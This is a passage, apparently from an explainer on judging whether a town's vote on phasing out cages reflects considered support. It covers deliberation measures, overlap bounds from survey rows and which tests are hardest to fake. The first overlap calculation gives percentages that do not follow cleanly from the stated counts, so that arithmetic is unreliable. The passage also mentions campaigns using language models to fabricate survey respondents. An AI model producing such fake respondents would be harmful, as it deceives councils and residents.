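| Opponents who switch after reading the campaigner's best argument | 30% | 10% |
| Supporters who can state the farmer's case to farmers' satisfaction | 60% | 20% |
| Supporters who still agree six months later | 85% | 50% |
| Supporters who keep their view after learning how the majority came about | 95% | 60% |

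Combining the rows puts bounds on how many respondents support a phase-out that bars new cages and still support it after hearing the other side. In the first vote, 540 of the 600 supporters think the statement rules out new cages, and 540 still agree after reading the farmer's argument. At least 480 must be in both groups, so the overlap is between 60% and 67.5% of respondents. In the second vote, the corresponding numbers are 75 and 90 out of 150, so the overlap is between 15 and 75 people, or 7.5% to 37.5% of respondents. If the council matched each person's answers, it could report the exact figures.

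The first result is much better evidence of considered support, but it does not prove that cages are wrong. A town where landlords had silenced one side could score well on strength and durability, but it would probably score worse on stating the farmer's case, because few residents would have heard it.

The council should not add the rows into a single quality score. An official would have to decide how much each row counted, and could choose weights that favoured the result he wanted. He could also concentrate on whichever row was easiest to improve.

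### Which measures are hardest to fake

Written answers are the easiest to fake. A chatbot can supply a reason, summarise the farmer's case, or rewrite a statement to suit a rubric. It can also make an online discussion more polite and better argued, which would raise the discussion's score on the Discourse Quality Index.

The Deliberative Reason Index is harder to fake by hand, because someone would have to make dozens of ratings fit a policy ranking. Language models make this easier. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's research software includes a function that has models answer the survey, optionally in an assigned role. A campaign could use the same technique to submit survey answers from fake respondents whose considerations and preferences match neatly. An official could also raise the score without fake respondents by removing statements that made residents look inconsistent.

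Measures that a campaign can't prepare for offer more protection. If the farmer and the campaigner each write several test cases and the council draws a few at random after the vote, nobody can coach supporters on the exact cases. Repeat interviews with a random sample are even harder to fake, as long as the council checks identities and keeps the names secret. A campaign would have to keep people persuaded for months without knowing whom the council would contact.

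A live conversation is probably the hardest test to fake. A resident would explain a farmer's case to him without notes and answer his questions, and other farmers would judge how well she understood it. This takes time, so the council could limit it to 60 randomly chosen supporters. It may also underrate people who are shy or less fluent, so the council could offer interpreters. With 60 people, the margin of error would be about 13 points, small enough to distinguish the 60% in the first vote from the 20% in the second.
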